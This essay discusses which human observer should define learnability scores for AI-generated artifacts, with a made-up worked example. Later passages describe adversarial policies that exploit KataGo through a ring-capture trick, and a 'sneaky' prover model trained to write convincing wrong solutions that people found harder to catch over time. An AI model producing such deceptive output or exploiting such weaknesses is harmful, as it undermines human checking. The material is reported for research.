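# Choosing the reference human observer when scoring machine artifacts for learnability

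## Why a learnability score needs a reference observer

In research on AI systems that keep producing new artifacts, such as game moves, strategies, proofs, programs or designs, learnability means how much studying a system's earlier artifacts helps someone handle its later ones. A learnability score measures this help, which depends on who is learning. A chess plan that a professional absorbs in an afternoon can baffle a beginner for years. The reference observer is the person, group or program used to define the score. The four obvious candidates are a novice with no training in the field, a domain expert with years of training, the population as a whole, and a person who studies with an AI system's help.

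### What people would score, and why

AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, has a chess habit that human masters noticed and named the "march of the rook's pawn". Press and Golubev (2026) describe it in *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*. When the opposing king has castled on the kingside, the program often pushes its h-pawn to h6, where it restricts the king. The plan is unfamiliar, but it can be described in one sentence. Other machine artifacts are harder to understand. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) point to FunSearch, a system that uses a language model to evolve programs that represent new mathematical knowledge. A machine-written proof can be harder still, since proof-checking software may confirm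 every line before any mathematician can explain why the theorem holds.

One reason to score machine artifacts for learnability is to find out whether people will get anything lasting from them. In *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) paid 1,155 people to find good routes through small networks. Each player made ten moves along links worth between −50 and +400 points. People tend to avoid the best strategy, which was to accept early losses to reach the 400-point links later. The players formed 30 populations of five generations each, and from the second generation on, everyone could study a player from the previous generation. In half of the populations, three of the eight first-generation players were machine players that had practised on 1,000 networks.

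Of the 600 people in the human-only populations, one discovered the strategy. In nine of the 15 mixed populations, people used it in every generation, including those that had never seen a machine play. In the other six, it appeared but died out. Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine discovery lasts among people when it is hard for them to find, learnable, and visibly better than what they did before. The discovery in their task is easy to learn because it can be summed up as "take the early loss". As a contrast, they name AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts protein structures, whose results are superhuman but, as of 2025, had not given anyone new intuitions about how proteins fold.

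Oversight is another reason. Hughes and colleagues argue that people who direct a system need to understand, at least partly, the significance of what it makes, and that they can't direct it in an informed way once the artifacts are beyond their understanding. A system that searches for novelty across all of mathematics, or all proteins, may also end up with obscure theorems and useless molecules. A learnability score can steer the search back towards things that people can use.

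These purposes may call for different observers. The person who oversees a system for designing proteins is presumably a biochemist, while the person who benefits from a new way of teaching fractions may be anyone.

### The definition

Hughes and colleagues propose a precise definition of an open-ended system, which is roughly one that keeps producing things that are new and still make sense in retrospect. In their setup, a system $S$ produces a sequence of artifacts $X_1, X_2, X_3, \dots$ while an observer $O$ watches. After seeing every artifact up to time $t$, the observer uses a statistical model to predict a later artifact $X_T$, and a loss $\ell(t,T)$ measures the prediction error. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over any randomness in the system.

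Novelty is the condition

$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

No matter when the observer stops learning, every later artifact is eventually followed by one that the observer predicts even worse.

Learnability is the condition

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

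In words, the observer always predicts any given artifact better after seeing more of the artifacts that came before it. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold.

Television noise shows why novelty and learnability are both needed. A screen of random noise is learnable up to a point, because the observer can form a better picture of the noise's distribution, but after that nothing on the screen is new. If somebody keeps switching the set to a new, arbitrary distribution, each switch can surprise the observer, but the observer never gets better at predicting the next distribution because the past ones don't help.

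Taken literally the learnability condition is very strict. The expected loss has to fall with every additional artifact, without exception, and no human being learns like that. Hughes and colleagues therefore offer a weaker version:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<T,\ \forall t' \text{ with } t<t'<T:\quad \mathbb{P}\big(\ell(t',T) \ge \ell(t,T)\big) < \delta.$$

In this version, the probability that further study leaves the observer no better off only has to be below some small $\delta$. Hughes and colleagues leave open whether $\delta$ should be constant or vary with the times involved. Tests on people will need something like this version, but a tolerance for chance failures does not cover a steady loss of knowledge. They give the example of someone who reads ever harder Wikipedia articles until their memory runs out. Once the reader has forgotten what a derivative is, the article on the chain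 rule gets harder again.

Both versions return a yes or a no. The natural way to get a score out of them is to report how much the loss falls,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)] - \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)],$$

instead of merely whether it falls. Nearly everything in that expression belongs to the observer: the model at time $t$ is what the observer knew at the start, the stretch from $t$ to $t'$ is the studying, and the observer brings the loss too. The system contributes the artifacts. It also follows that a single artifact has no learnability by itself under this definition, because there has to be a later one to try the learning out on.

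An earlier definition also depends on an observer, which may be a human user or an algorithm. Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, call a process open-ended if, at any time, it will later produce something the observer considers new. This definition requires only novelty, and they admit that a naive observer would therefore accept a process that merely sets the goal of counting to ever larger numbers. Safety researchers have since used the definition that adds learnability. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026) adopt it in *Position*, with a separate symbol for the observer's state of knowledge, and remark that it introduces subjectivity. They worry that novelty weakens safety checks, because if some later artifact is always harder to predict than the present one, an observer who finds today's artifacts harmless has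 little assurance about later ones.

### Which humans?

Hughes and colleagues illustrate how open-endedness depends on the observer by imagining three observers of the same aircraft-designing system. A mouse finds each design novel but can't grasp the principles behind it, so the system is not open-ended for the mouse. A person who studies aerospace engineering finds the designs new and can learn from them, so the system is open-ended for that person. A superintelligent alien with vast knowledge of aerospace would understand every design but might find none of them new, in which case the system would not be open-ended for the alien.

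The paper calls the choice of observer "a free parameter of great importance" and treats humans as the most important class of observers. It gives two reasons: the artifacts should be valuable to individuals and to society, and a superhuman system with a better memory could keep finding its own output learnable long after people could no longer follow it. The paper does not specify which humans should be the observers. Its examples include a person studying aerospace engineering, a research student who reads another laboratory's papers, expert Go players, and a forgetful reader of Wikipedia, who might not agree on what is learnable.

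In Go, AlphaZero late in its training is learnable for experts but not for average players. Hughes and colleagues remark that AlphaZero becomes novel to an average player earlier in its training than to an expert, and that at some point the average player can no longer work out how to improve by studying so unusual a style. Experts have kept learning from such programs, and in one study chess grandmasters learned from a handful of AlphaZero's positions. An oracle that already knew the perfect strategy would never find any of AlphaZero's play novel.

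Hughes and colleagues raise a possible objection to the need for a reference observer, which is that all reasonable observers might eventually reach the same verdict. If reasonable observers are those whose predictions eventually approximate Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that weighs all computable hypotheses and favours the simple ones, they would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended. Hughes and colleagues treat this convergence as an open question. Even if it happens, a real person has at best a career in which to learn, and the average Go player will never study enough to reach that agreement. Their other reply to the charge of subjectivity seems to me much sounder for practical purposes. Once somebody fixes the observer, the verdict becomes objective, and people can prove theorems about it and run experiments.

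### Five things to state

To specify an observer, one has to set the parts of the formula that belong to the observer and a threshold, five things in all.

- Prior knowledge, or what the observer knows before meeting the first artifact.
- The study budget, which is the time the observer may spend before the test.
- The tools allowed, both during study and during the test. A test is unaided if the observer sits it without the AI help that was on hand during study.
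- The test itself. A transfer test uses new cases, where a weaker test would go back over the cases that the observer studied. Brinkmann and colleagues' players took what amounts to an unaided transfer test, since they had to solve fresh networks by themselves.
- The pass mark: how much improvement counts and, if the observer is a group, how many of its members have to show it.

Hughes and colleagues also require the loss to be fixed in advance, without knowledge of the system, and this constraint carries over to the test. An observer who could choose the loss afterwards might ignore the artifacts and score something else.

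Press and Golubev's careful metric for chess explanations shows what happens when some of these are missing. They take 100 positions from master-level games, each with a good move and a weaker alternative. Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, plays out several continuations of both. A language model is given four boards that follow each move and must propose a motif, a feature such as "White has the safer king", written as a short Python function that returns true or false for any board. The motif is tested on 24 new boards. Eight follow the good move, eight follow the weaker move, and eight are near misses, in which play starts correctly but a later mistake loses the advantage. The motif's score is its accuracy on the group where it does worst. When Press and Golubev asked Anthropic's Fable 5 directly for motifs, the average score was 3.1%. With their method, BinProp, in which a model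 first builds a library of tested motifs, the average was 29.6%.

This is a demanding transfer test, but the learner is the Python function. A separate step writes the English explanation afterwards, and that explanation does not affect the score. Press and Golubev say they measure whether ideas generalise to new positions, so this is not a flaw in the metric. It would be a mistake, though, to read 29.6% as a measure of what people can learn.

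One motif that illustrates the gap is a rule Anthropic's Opus 5 came up with about how dangerous it is for each side to move. The rule compares the percentage of each player's legal moves that could cost that player the piece being moved, and it holds when the opponent's percentage is at least 12 points higher than one's own. Is this rule learnable?

We can't say whether the rule is learnable without stating what the observer already knows. A person who does not yet see when a piece is in danger cannot begin to apply it, while a strong player may already have a rough feeling for it and call it something like "tied up". The study budget matters because that feeling, if it can be trained at all, presumably takes many games to train. An observer with ten minutes would learn little more than the wording of the rule. Tools affect the answer most. A chess position typically offers about 35 legal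 moves, so nobody will compute two percentages during a timed game. Anyone with a laptop can compute them instantly, but may learn nothing by doing so.

The choice of test would matter even if everything else were fixed. A person might be able to spot the motif on a new board, choose the better of two moves, or explain why that move is better, yet fail the other two tests. Hughes and colleagues don't distinguish between two kinds of test. Their formula is about predicting artifacts, but their average Go player fails to improve his own play.

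Press and Golubev set no pass mark, and the raw percentage is easy to misread. A rule that tossed a coin for every board would average about 35% under their scoring, the expected lowest of three results out of eight. Their best method scores below that. Real motifs do worse than coin tosses because they tend to give the same answer on a good board and on its near miss, and one bad group lowers the whole score. Even so, sets of motifs that score higher agree more often with Stockfish about which continuation is better. It would still be hard to say whether 29.6% is a pass.

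In the study, fifteen titled players compared pairs of explanations and chose the higher-scoring one 60.8% of the time, with a confidence interval from 49.8% to 71.5%. On questions where the players were unanimous, the figure rose to 77.5%. So experts lean towards the explanations that score well, at least when they agree with each other. The study did not test whether they, or anyone else, played better chess afterwards.

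Rankings of artifacts by learnability can change completely when the learner changes. Cui, Ling and Ng (2026), in *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*, have a language model turn a small tree of engine moves into a written plan, and they judge the plan by how well somebody plays with it. Thirty university students, most of them casual players, averaged 0.437 without the plans and 0.513 with them, on a scale where 0.722 is perfect play. When Press and Golubev tested an adapted version of the method on their own metric, it scored 2.4%, slightly below asking the model directly. The comparison is rough, since a different model wrote the plans and the positions were quieter than Cui and colleagues' puzzles. The two results are still compatible, because the students could read the plan while they played the puzzle it described. That setup tests neither transfer nor unaided play,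 and a plan can be excellent for it without containing any general rule.

Cui and colleagues also changed the test while keeping the same students and texts. When the opponent could answer with any of three strong replies, students gained slightly more from human-written plans than from machine-written ones (0.531 against 0.513). When the opponent always made the engine's preferred reply, students gained more from the machine-written plans (0.604 against 0.573). These differences are weak evidence because they are small compared with the spread between students, about 0.12 to 0.13 in each condition. Still, reporting only one of the tests would have made one kind of plan look better.

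### Turning the observer into something measurable

A written specification still has to be turned into a source of scores, and Hughes and colleagues list three ways to do it. The direct way is a panel of people who judge or predict the artifacts, much as visitors to the website Picbreeder chose which computer-generated pictures to breed further. The second is to fit a learner, a statistical model that updates as each artifact arrives, and measure its loss. The Maia chess programs, which researchers trained to play as humans do, are related, but they model how people play at one moment, not how they learn. The third is to have a language model judge the artifacts, on the theory that it has absorbed much of what people find interesting. This is inexpensive, and researchers already do it. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaces the human choosers in a rebuilt Picbreeder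 with models that can read images. *TerraLingua* (2026) uses an "AI Anthropologist" to score the novelty of texts that a community of language-model agents produces, relative to the texts that existed at the time.

All of these observers can grade the system from outside, but a proxy observer is part of it. The proxy stands in for the human observer during the system's search for artifacts, and its judgements steer that search towards ones the human should find novel and learnable. Hughes and colleagues suggest language models for this role. They also count AlphaGo, AlphaZero's predecessor, as a system that observes itself, because it improves by learning from its own play.

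A proxy observer's usefulness depends on how closely it resembles the person it replaces. Cui and colleagues gave the same plans to o3, an OpenAI language model, as a substitute for the students. On the harder test, o3 gained more from the machine-written plans, while the students gained more from the human-written ones. This suggests that a search using o3 as its proxy observer would favour the kind of text that helped the students less.

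## How the choice changes which artifacts pass: a worked example

The small example below uses simple arithmetic to show how the choice of observer affects the result. All of its numbers are made up, including the study hours, the mix of people in the population and the benefit of tutoring.

In this example, an AI system working in one branch of mathematics has produced three artifacts. A is a shortcut for a kind of counting puzzle and requires no preparation. B is a method that relies on four ideas from the field, and C is a proof that relies on those four and six later ones. The ten ideas are ordered like the chapters of a textbook. Novices know none of them, intermediates know the first four, and experts know all ten.

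Everybody takes the same unaided transfer test. The hours of study that a person needs to succeed at it are

$$H = \frac{5m + s}{k},$$

where $m$ is the number of prerequisites the person still lacks, $s$ is the artifact's own study time in hours, and $k$ is a tutoring multiplier. Each missing prerequisite takes five hours. The artifact's own study time is 2 hours for A, 3 for B and 6 for C. The multiplier is 1 for a person who studies alone and 2 for a person whose tutor lets them learn twice as fast. An artifact passes if the observer needs at most 20 hours.

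Education researchers have long measured learning in hours. In John Carroll's 1963 model, achievement depends on the time a student spends compared with the time the student needs. According to EduTech Wiki's *Carroll model of school learning*, Carroll defined aptitude for a task as the time a student needs to reach an acceptable standard, given the best instruction and motivation. The invented formula estimates that time from what the person already knows.

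### Novices, intermediates and experts

A novice who studies alone needs 2 hours for A, 5 × 4 + 3 = 23 hours for B and 5 × 10 + 6 = 56 hours for C, so only A passes. An intermediate needs 2, 3 and 36 hours, so A and B pass. An expert already has all the background knowledge and needs 2, 3 and 6 hours, so all three pass.

The novice spends 50 of the 56 hours for C on prerequisites rather than on the proof itself. If a rewrite cut the proof's own study time to zero, the expert's time would fall from six hours to zero, but the novice would still need 50 hours and C would still fail. A score defined for novices would therefore barely change even if the system got much better at explaining its proofs.

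The 20-hour limit also matters, since the novice would pass B with 23 hours. Hughes and colleagues include a similar limit in their definition. Each observer has a time horizon, the period over which they watch a system, and the verdict can change with its length. They estimate that AdA, an agent that learns tasks in a simulated 3D world, stays open-ended for about a month of training before its new abilities start to level off.

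So far the expert's list has included everything on the novice's. That changes if an artifact must also teach the observer something new. If the expert already knows A and B, the expert passes only C while the novice still passes only A, so their lists no longer overlap. The expert is in a similar but less extreme position to Hughes and colleagues' alien.

B is on neither list because it is too hard for the novice and too familiar to the expert, although an intermediate could learn it in three hours. If the system's designers used only novices and experts as observers, they might discard the artifact that suits intermediates.

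### Averaging over a population

Now suppose the observer is a population of 70% novices, 25% intermediates and 5% experts. One way to get a single score is to imagine an average person, who would know 0.25 × 4 + 0.05 × 10 = 1.5 prerequisites. This person would lack 2.5 of the four that B requires and would need 5 × 2.5 + 3 = 15.5 hours to learn it. B passes, although 70% of the population needs 23 hours and cannot learn it in time.

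B still passes if we average the hours instead. Novices need 23 hours and everyone else needs 3, so the average is 0.7 × 23 + 0.3 × 3 = 17 hours. This exceeds the 15.5 because experts know six prerequisites that B doesn't require, which raise the average person's knowledge but save nobody any time on B. By average hours, B would keep passing until novices made up more than 85% of the population.

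Using the average can also fail an artifact that most people could learn. In a research institute with 60% experts and 40% novices, the average time for C would be 0.6 × 6 + 0.4 × 56 = 26 hours. C would fail, even though the experts, who make up most of the staff, could learn it in six hours. Similarly, *Cognitive and skill acquisition trajectories in school-based music education* describes its average practice curve as a summary of the population, not a law for any one learner.

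Counting the people who can learn each artifact in time avoids these distortions. In the original population, everyone can learn A, 30% can learn B and 5% can learn C. But someone must then decide how many people are enough. If at least half must succeed, only A passes. If a quarter is enough, B passes too, and if 5% is enough, so does C.

### Adding a tutor

If the novice studies with an AI tutor that makes study three times as fast, but takes the test without it, the novice needs 0.7 hours for A, 7.7 for B and 18.7 for C. All three artifacts then pass, as they did for the expert who studied alone.

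This result depends on the multiplier of 3, which is assumed, not measured from a real tutor. The smallest multiplier that works is the number of hours a person needs alone divided by 20. For the novice, it is 23/20 = 1.15 for B and 56/20 = 2.8 for C. With a multiplier of 2.7, the novice would need 20.7 hours for C, so C would fail. The intermediate needs a multiplier of at least 1.8 for C.

The share of the population that can learn C therefore rises in jumps. If everyone had the same tutor, the share would be 5% for a multiplier below 1.8, 30% from 1.8 up to 2.8, and 100% at 2.8 or above. Two evaluators who estimated the same tutor's benefit at 2.7 and 2.9 would disagree about 70% of the population. Their verdicts could also change with every new version of the tutor.

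The verdict can also change with the estimated time to learn a prerequisite. With a multiplier of exactly 3, the novice passes C only if a prerequisite takes no more than 5.4 hours to learn. An error of less than half an hour in the estimate would be enough to reverse the result.

The formula also applies the same multiplier to all of a person's study, as if a tutor helped equally with textbook material and with a proof nobody had seen before. For new machine artifacts, it seems more natural to assume that the tutor speeds up only the prerequisites, since far more teaching material exists for them. Suppose the tutor triples the speed of learning the prerequisites but doesn't help with the proof. The novice then needs 50/3 + 6 = 22.7 hours, and C fails. For C to pass, the multiplier on the prerequisites would have to be about 3.6.

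### The results side by side

The table gives the hours that each observer needs. An artifact passes at 20 hours or fewer.

| Observer | A | B | C | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 2 | 23 | 56 | A |
| Intermediate | 2 | 3 | 36 | A, B |
| Expert | 2 | 3 | 6 | A, B, C |
| Expert who must learn something new | already known | already known | 6 | C |
| Imaginary average person | 2 | 15.5 | 48.5 | A, B |
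| Average of everyone's hours | 2 | 17 | 48.5 | A, B |
| Novice with a tutor (multiplier 3) | 0.7 | 7.7 | 18.7 | A, B, C |

### What the formula leaves out

Under this formula, two people with the same prior knowledge and the same tutor need the same number of hours. There is some evidence for that simplification in a 2023 study by Koedinger and colleagues, which Lee, Klotz and colleagues re-examine in *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (2026). The 2023 study used the practice records of nearly 7,000 learners to estimate how many attempts a student needs to answer 80% of questions on a typical skill correctly. Starting knowledge mattered much more than learning speed. A student at the 25th percentile of starting knowledge needed about 13 attempts, and a student at the 75th percentile needed about 4. The same comparison for learning speed gave about 8 attempts and 7.

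*Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not*, a study of general chemistry, similarly found that less prepared students started lower but improved at about the same rate as their classmates. *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning* (Brod, 2021) discusses a meta-analysis in which prior knowledge predicted how much students knew at the end of a course but, on average, not how much they had gained. The invented experts' lead likewise comes from their higher starting point.

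Lee and colleagues give a reason to doubt the small difference in learning speed. Some students in the records practised a skill a handful of times and others hundreds of times, and the original model fitted a straight line to each student's progress. Learning usually slows with practice, so a line through many attempts tends to be flatter than a line through a few. When Lee and colleagues kept only each student's first ten attempts at each skill, the estimated spread in learning speed rose by a median of 118% across 20 datasets, while the estimated spread in starting knowledge barely changed. They do not establish how much of the increase comes from the shape of learning curves and how much from other causes, such as tutoring programs that stop giving exercises to students who have mastered a skill.

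Learning speed may also vary more in hours than in attempts, since some people take longer over each attempt. Prat, Madhyastha and colleagues (2020), in *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, gave 36 adults with no programming experience ten 45-minute sessions of an online Python course. The fastest learner moved through the lessons two and a half times as fast as the slowest, and faster learners also tended to do better on the tests afterwards. If the invented novices varied as much around their average of 23 hours for B, the fastest would need about 14 hours and pass, and the slowest would need more than 35.

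Bloom (1978), an education researcher who built on Carroll's model, put the initial gap higher, with slower students needing perhaps five times as long as faster ones. He also reported that when students got feedback and individual help, the gap shrank over a series of lessons until it was difficult to measure. He was summarising his own group's research in a conference speech, so independent evidence would be welcome. If he was right, a person's learning speed depends partly on how they were taught earlier, and no single number would describe it.

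Forgetting mostly affects the expert. The formula treats a prerequisite as either known or missing, but people lose knowledge they don't use. Ellis and colleagues, cited in *Long-Term Knowledge Retention of Biochemistry Among Medical Students in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia*, found that students lost about a third of unused knowledge after one year and about half after two. The rate differs by subject. According to *Retention of knowledge and perceived relevance of basic sciences*, D'Eon retested medical students after ten months and found losses of 13% in immunology and 46.5% in neuroanatomy.

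These percentages can't go straight into the formula because they describe test results, not hours. A measure that the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus introduced in the 19th century would fit better. *Why Ebbinghaus’ savings method from 1885 is a very ‘pure’ measure* defines it as

$$Q = \frac{L - L_t}{L},$$

where $L$ is the time a person took to learn something originally and $L_t$ is the time they take to relearn it later. If relearning takes half as long, the savings $Q$ are 0.5. An expert who had to relearn all ten prerequisites with savings of 0.5 would spend 25 hours on them and need 31 hours for C, which would fail. C passes for this expert only if the savings are at least 0.72. An expert who uses the ten ideas every week has no such problem, so a specification that says only "ten years of training" would leave out something important.

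Wrong beliefs can make a person worse off than having no knowledge. *Mapping lower secondary school students’ conceptions of three aspects* explains that learning is easy when new concepts agree with what a student already thinks, and often harder when they conflict. But under the formula, more knowledge never adds hours. The tutored novice passes C with little to spare, and one false belief that took five extra hours to correct would raise the total to 61/3 = 20.3 hours. Experts could have this problem too if a machine's strategy contradicts their training.

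The example also simplifies by putting the prerequisites in a single ordered list. In most subjects the prerequisites branch, so two people who each know four ideas may know different ones. A geometer and a statistician could both be experts in mathematics and still pass different artifacts, even without the rule that an artifact must teach something new, so "expert" would be too vague to define an observer.

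Finally, the formula leaves out motivation. Carroll's model includes it as perseverance, which he measured as the time a student is willing to spend. We can add this to the example by limiting the observer to 20 hours or the time after which they would give up, whichever is shorter. Bloom observed that students with little confidence in their ability to learn rarely persevere for long when they meet difficulties, and many novices may lack that confidence. A novice who would give up after 15 hours needs a tutoring multiplier of about 3.7 for C to pass.

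## The case for the novice

In the worked example, the counting shortcut was the only one of the three artifacts that a novice could learn in time. People who favour the novice as reference observer see this strictness as an advantage, because everyone else who met the shortcut for the first time could learn it too. If a person with ordinary general knowledge and no training in a field can learn an artifact in a few hours, nearly any adult who wants to can do the same.

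Choosing the novice as the reference observer also avoids reliance on intermediaries. When only experts can learn from an artifact, everyone else has to take their word that it is sound, useful and harmless. That is uncomfortable if there are few such experts or most of them work for the company that built the system.

A further reason to care about novices comes from *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, in which Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose AI systems that teach their users. They fear that people's understanding of language models will fall behind the models' progress. They think lay people are particularly at risk, because opaque technologies have often deepened social divides or shut people out. They support this with a brief appeal to history and no measurements. If they are right, a score based on experts would miss the harm, because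 experts could keep learning from each new system while most people understood less and less of what these systems produced.

Finally, the novice changes slowly. Go professionals have had about ten years to study the moves of AlphaGo and its successors, so a Go expert in 2026 is a different observer from one in 2016, while someone who has never played Go is much the same. Every new test needs new novices, because people stop being novices by studying, but novices are easy to find. Press and Golubev had fifteen titled players to judge their chess explanations, while the organisation behind the ARC puzzles has recruited hundreds of members of the public for each of its last two tests.

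### How ARC Prize tests people

The ARC Prize Foundation makes puzzles that are meant to be easy for people and hard for AI systems. It designs them to require only what it calls Core Knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist, shapes can be symmetrical and some things act with a purpose. In ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid.

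In *ARC-AGI-2*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2025) tested their puzzles on 407 people with a wide range of jobs. Up to 34 people at a time worked alone at computers in a conference room for 90 minutes. Each earned $115 to $150, plus $5 for each puzzle they solved. A candidate puzzle went forward only if at least two people each solved at least one of its test grids within two attempts. Between two and ten people attempted each puzzle in the final set. Across all the candidates, including those later dropped, people solved 62% of the test grids they attempted.

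ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 486 members of the public played candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game once, with a 30-minute cutoff. The foundation considered a game for inclusion only if at least two of them independently completed every level. Six or more people solved many of the games. When a game failed this test, its developer studied recordings of where players got stuck and revised it. The foundation tested 414 candidates, and the final sets contain 135 games.

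This is a nearly complete specification of a novice observer, covering the prior knowledge (Core Knowledge), the time limit (half an hour), the tools (none), the test and the pass mark. An organisation can therefore define an untrained observer precisely and find several hundred.

The pass mark is lower than it sounds. If only one person in ten could solve a certain game, at least two of ten randomly chosen testers would still solve it about 26% of the time. If one person in five could solve it, the figure would be 62%. So when the foundation reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means only that every game had at least two solvers. A typical person might fail many of them.

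The foundation's scoring also leaves out the people who failed. An AI system's score on a level is

$$\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a cap, where $a$ is the number of actions the system took and $h$ is the human baseline. To find $h$, the foundation ranks the testers who completed the level by how few actions they used and takes the one in the middle, or just below the middle if the number is even. With four or five completions, that is the third-best. The reference is a novice who succeeded, and on a hard level this may describe a small minority of the ten.

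ARC provides little evidence about whether novices could learn from machine artifacts. People designed its puzzles to be easy for people, and most of the testing measures whether someone can solve a puzzle, not whether studying earlier artifacts helps with later ones. The games come closer to testing this kind of learning, because the first level works as a tutorial and later levels combine what the player has already learned.

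Chollet and colleagues also found no clear relationship between performance and any background factor they recorded, including occupation, programming skill and mathematical training. That is the result to hope for from puzzles that require no learned knowledge, but readers need the prerequisites to follow a machine-written proof.

### A machine discovery that amateurs can use

A Go strategy that researchers found by machine search suggests that what a novice can learn need not be trivial. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, an open-source program, plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program, an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves in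 those games.

The first adversary won by tricking KataGo into ending the game early. Wang and colleagues blocked that trick and trained a new adversary, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, and its estimate often dropped only one move before it lost the ring.

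This strategy was hard to find. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet the strategy can be described in one sentence. The early-loss strategy in Brinkmann and colleagues' experiment was also hard to find but easy to describe.

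A person could use the Go strategy too. Kellin Pelrine, a member of the research team, studied the adversary's games and then played without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used the strategy against KataGo and four other strong programs. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board game ever*, which relays a Financial Times report, quotes Pelrine saying that the strategy was "not completely trivial" to learn but not "super-difficult" either.

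Pelrine was not a novice, however. Vice's *A Human Amateur Beat a Top Go-Playing AI Using a Simple Trick* places him one level below the top amateur rank and reports that even intermediate players could exploit the weakness. The attacker has to keep stones alive inside the ring while it closes, which is probably too hard for someone who has just learned the rules.

Defending against the attack is easier. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) write in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that people can easily tell novices how to defend, although the team did not test this on novices. *Human games*, the project's collection of game records, lists two games in which Tony Wang, described there as a Go novice, beat the ring-building adversary by 65.5 and 36.5 points. He helped create the adversary, so he knew its plan. The strategy is therefore a good example of a machine discovery that amateurs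 can learn, but a weaker example of one that complete beginners can learn.

KataGo has learned this lesson less well than people have. In December 2022 its developer began starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. The original adversary then stopped winning, but after further training it won 47% of its games against one of the improved versions. Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: the developer's special practice positions, nine rounds of training the attacker and defender in turn, and a different type of neural network. New ring attacks beat all three. Against the program trained for nine rounds, an attacker trained with less than 5% as much computing won 81% of games at one superhuman setting.

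The new attacks used rings and inner groups of different shapes. Tseng and colleagues judge that all of them are about equally easy for a person to defend against, while KataGo had to learn each variation separately. If they are right, people who understand the idea can apply it to new cases, which is what a transfer test would measure. One strategy can't show how common such discoveries are, especially since this one became famous partly because it is so easy to explain.

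### Training a model to write for a weaker reader

If novices are the right readers, developers could train AI systems to write for them. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried something similar at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. They first rewarded a model only for correct answers. The answers improved, but the written solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible, and people judged them more slowly and less accurately.

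Their alternative involves a large model, the prover, and a much smaller one, the verifier. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. The prover then writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it should be correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role it should be wrong and convincing. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and the solution fits the role,}\\ -V' & \text{if } V' > 0 \text{ and it does not,}\\ -1 & \text{if } V' \le 0,\end{cases}$$

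where $V'$ is the verifier's score for the solution minus its average score for the prover's solutions to that problem. After each round, a fresh verifier trains on the new solutions, including the deceptive ones, and the prover has to convince that verifier next.

For the main human test, 75 paid workers judged whether solutions were correct. They had 45 seconds for each and could not use scratch paper, a calculator or an AI system. Each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions. Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgements and excluded four workers who did no better than guessing. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions faster and more accurately. By the end, these solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and many more of them were correct. The prover still solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers,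 a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax".

So a weak model can stand in for a hurried human reader, at least in this subject. The method worked when the verifier was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's size, measured by the computing used to train it. With a verifier ten thousand times smaller than the prover, training became unstable and the solutions filled up with empty phrases. With a verifier as large as the prover, the solutions were often correct but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very small verifier may be unable to check anything, although they can't rule out poorly chosen training settings. If they are right, a reference reader can know too little, because a reader who can't follow the subject gives a system no useful target.

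Kirchner and colleagues measured checking, not learning. They limited each person to four hours, partly to prevent learning, and did not tell people whether their judgements were right. The workers were short of time but not really novices, since most adults already have the prerequisites for grade-school mathematics. The result supports writing for hurried readers, but is much weaker evidence about readers who lack ten prerequisites.

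In an earlier pilot, people became worse at spotting the sneaky prover's mistakes as its training went on. The pilot had only ten judges, who saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have distorted the result. But if it holds up, untrained readers sometimes need intermediaries, because a wrong text can convince them. A learnability test for novices should therefore ask them to solve new problems, so that feeling they understood isn't enough to pass.

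### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that a novice standard excludes most advanced knowledge. In the worked example, the prerequisites alone prevent the novice from learning the proof. Much of research mathematics or molecular biology is presumably more like that proof than like the Go strategy.

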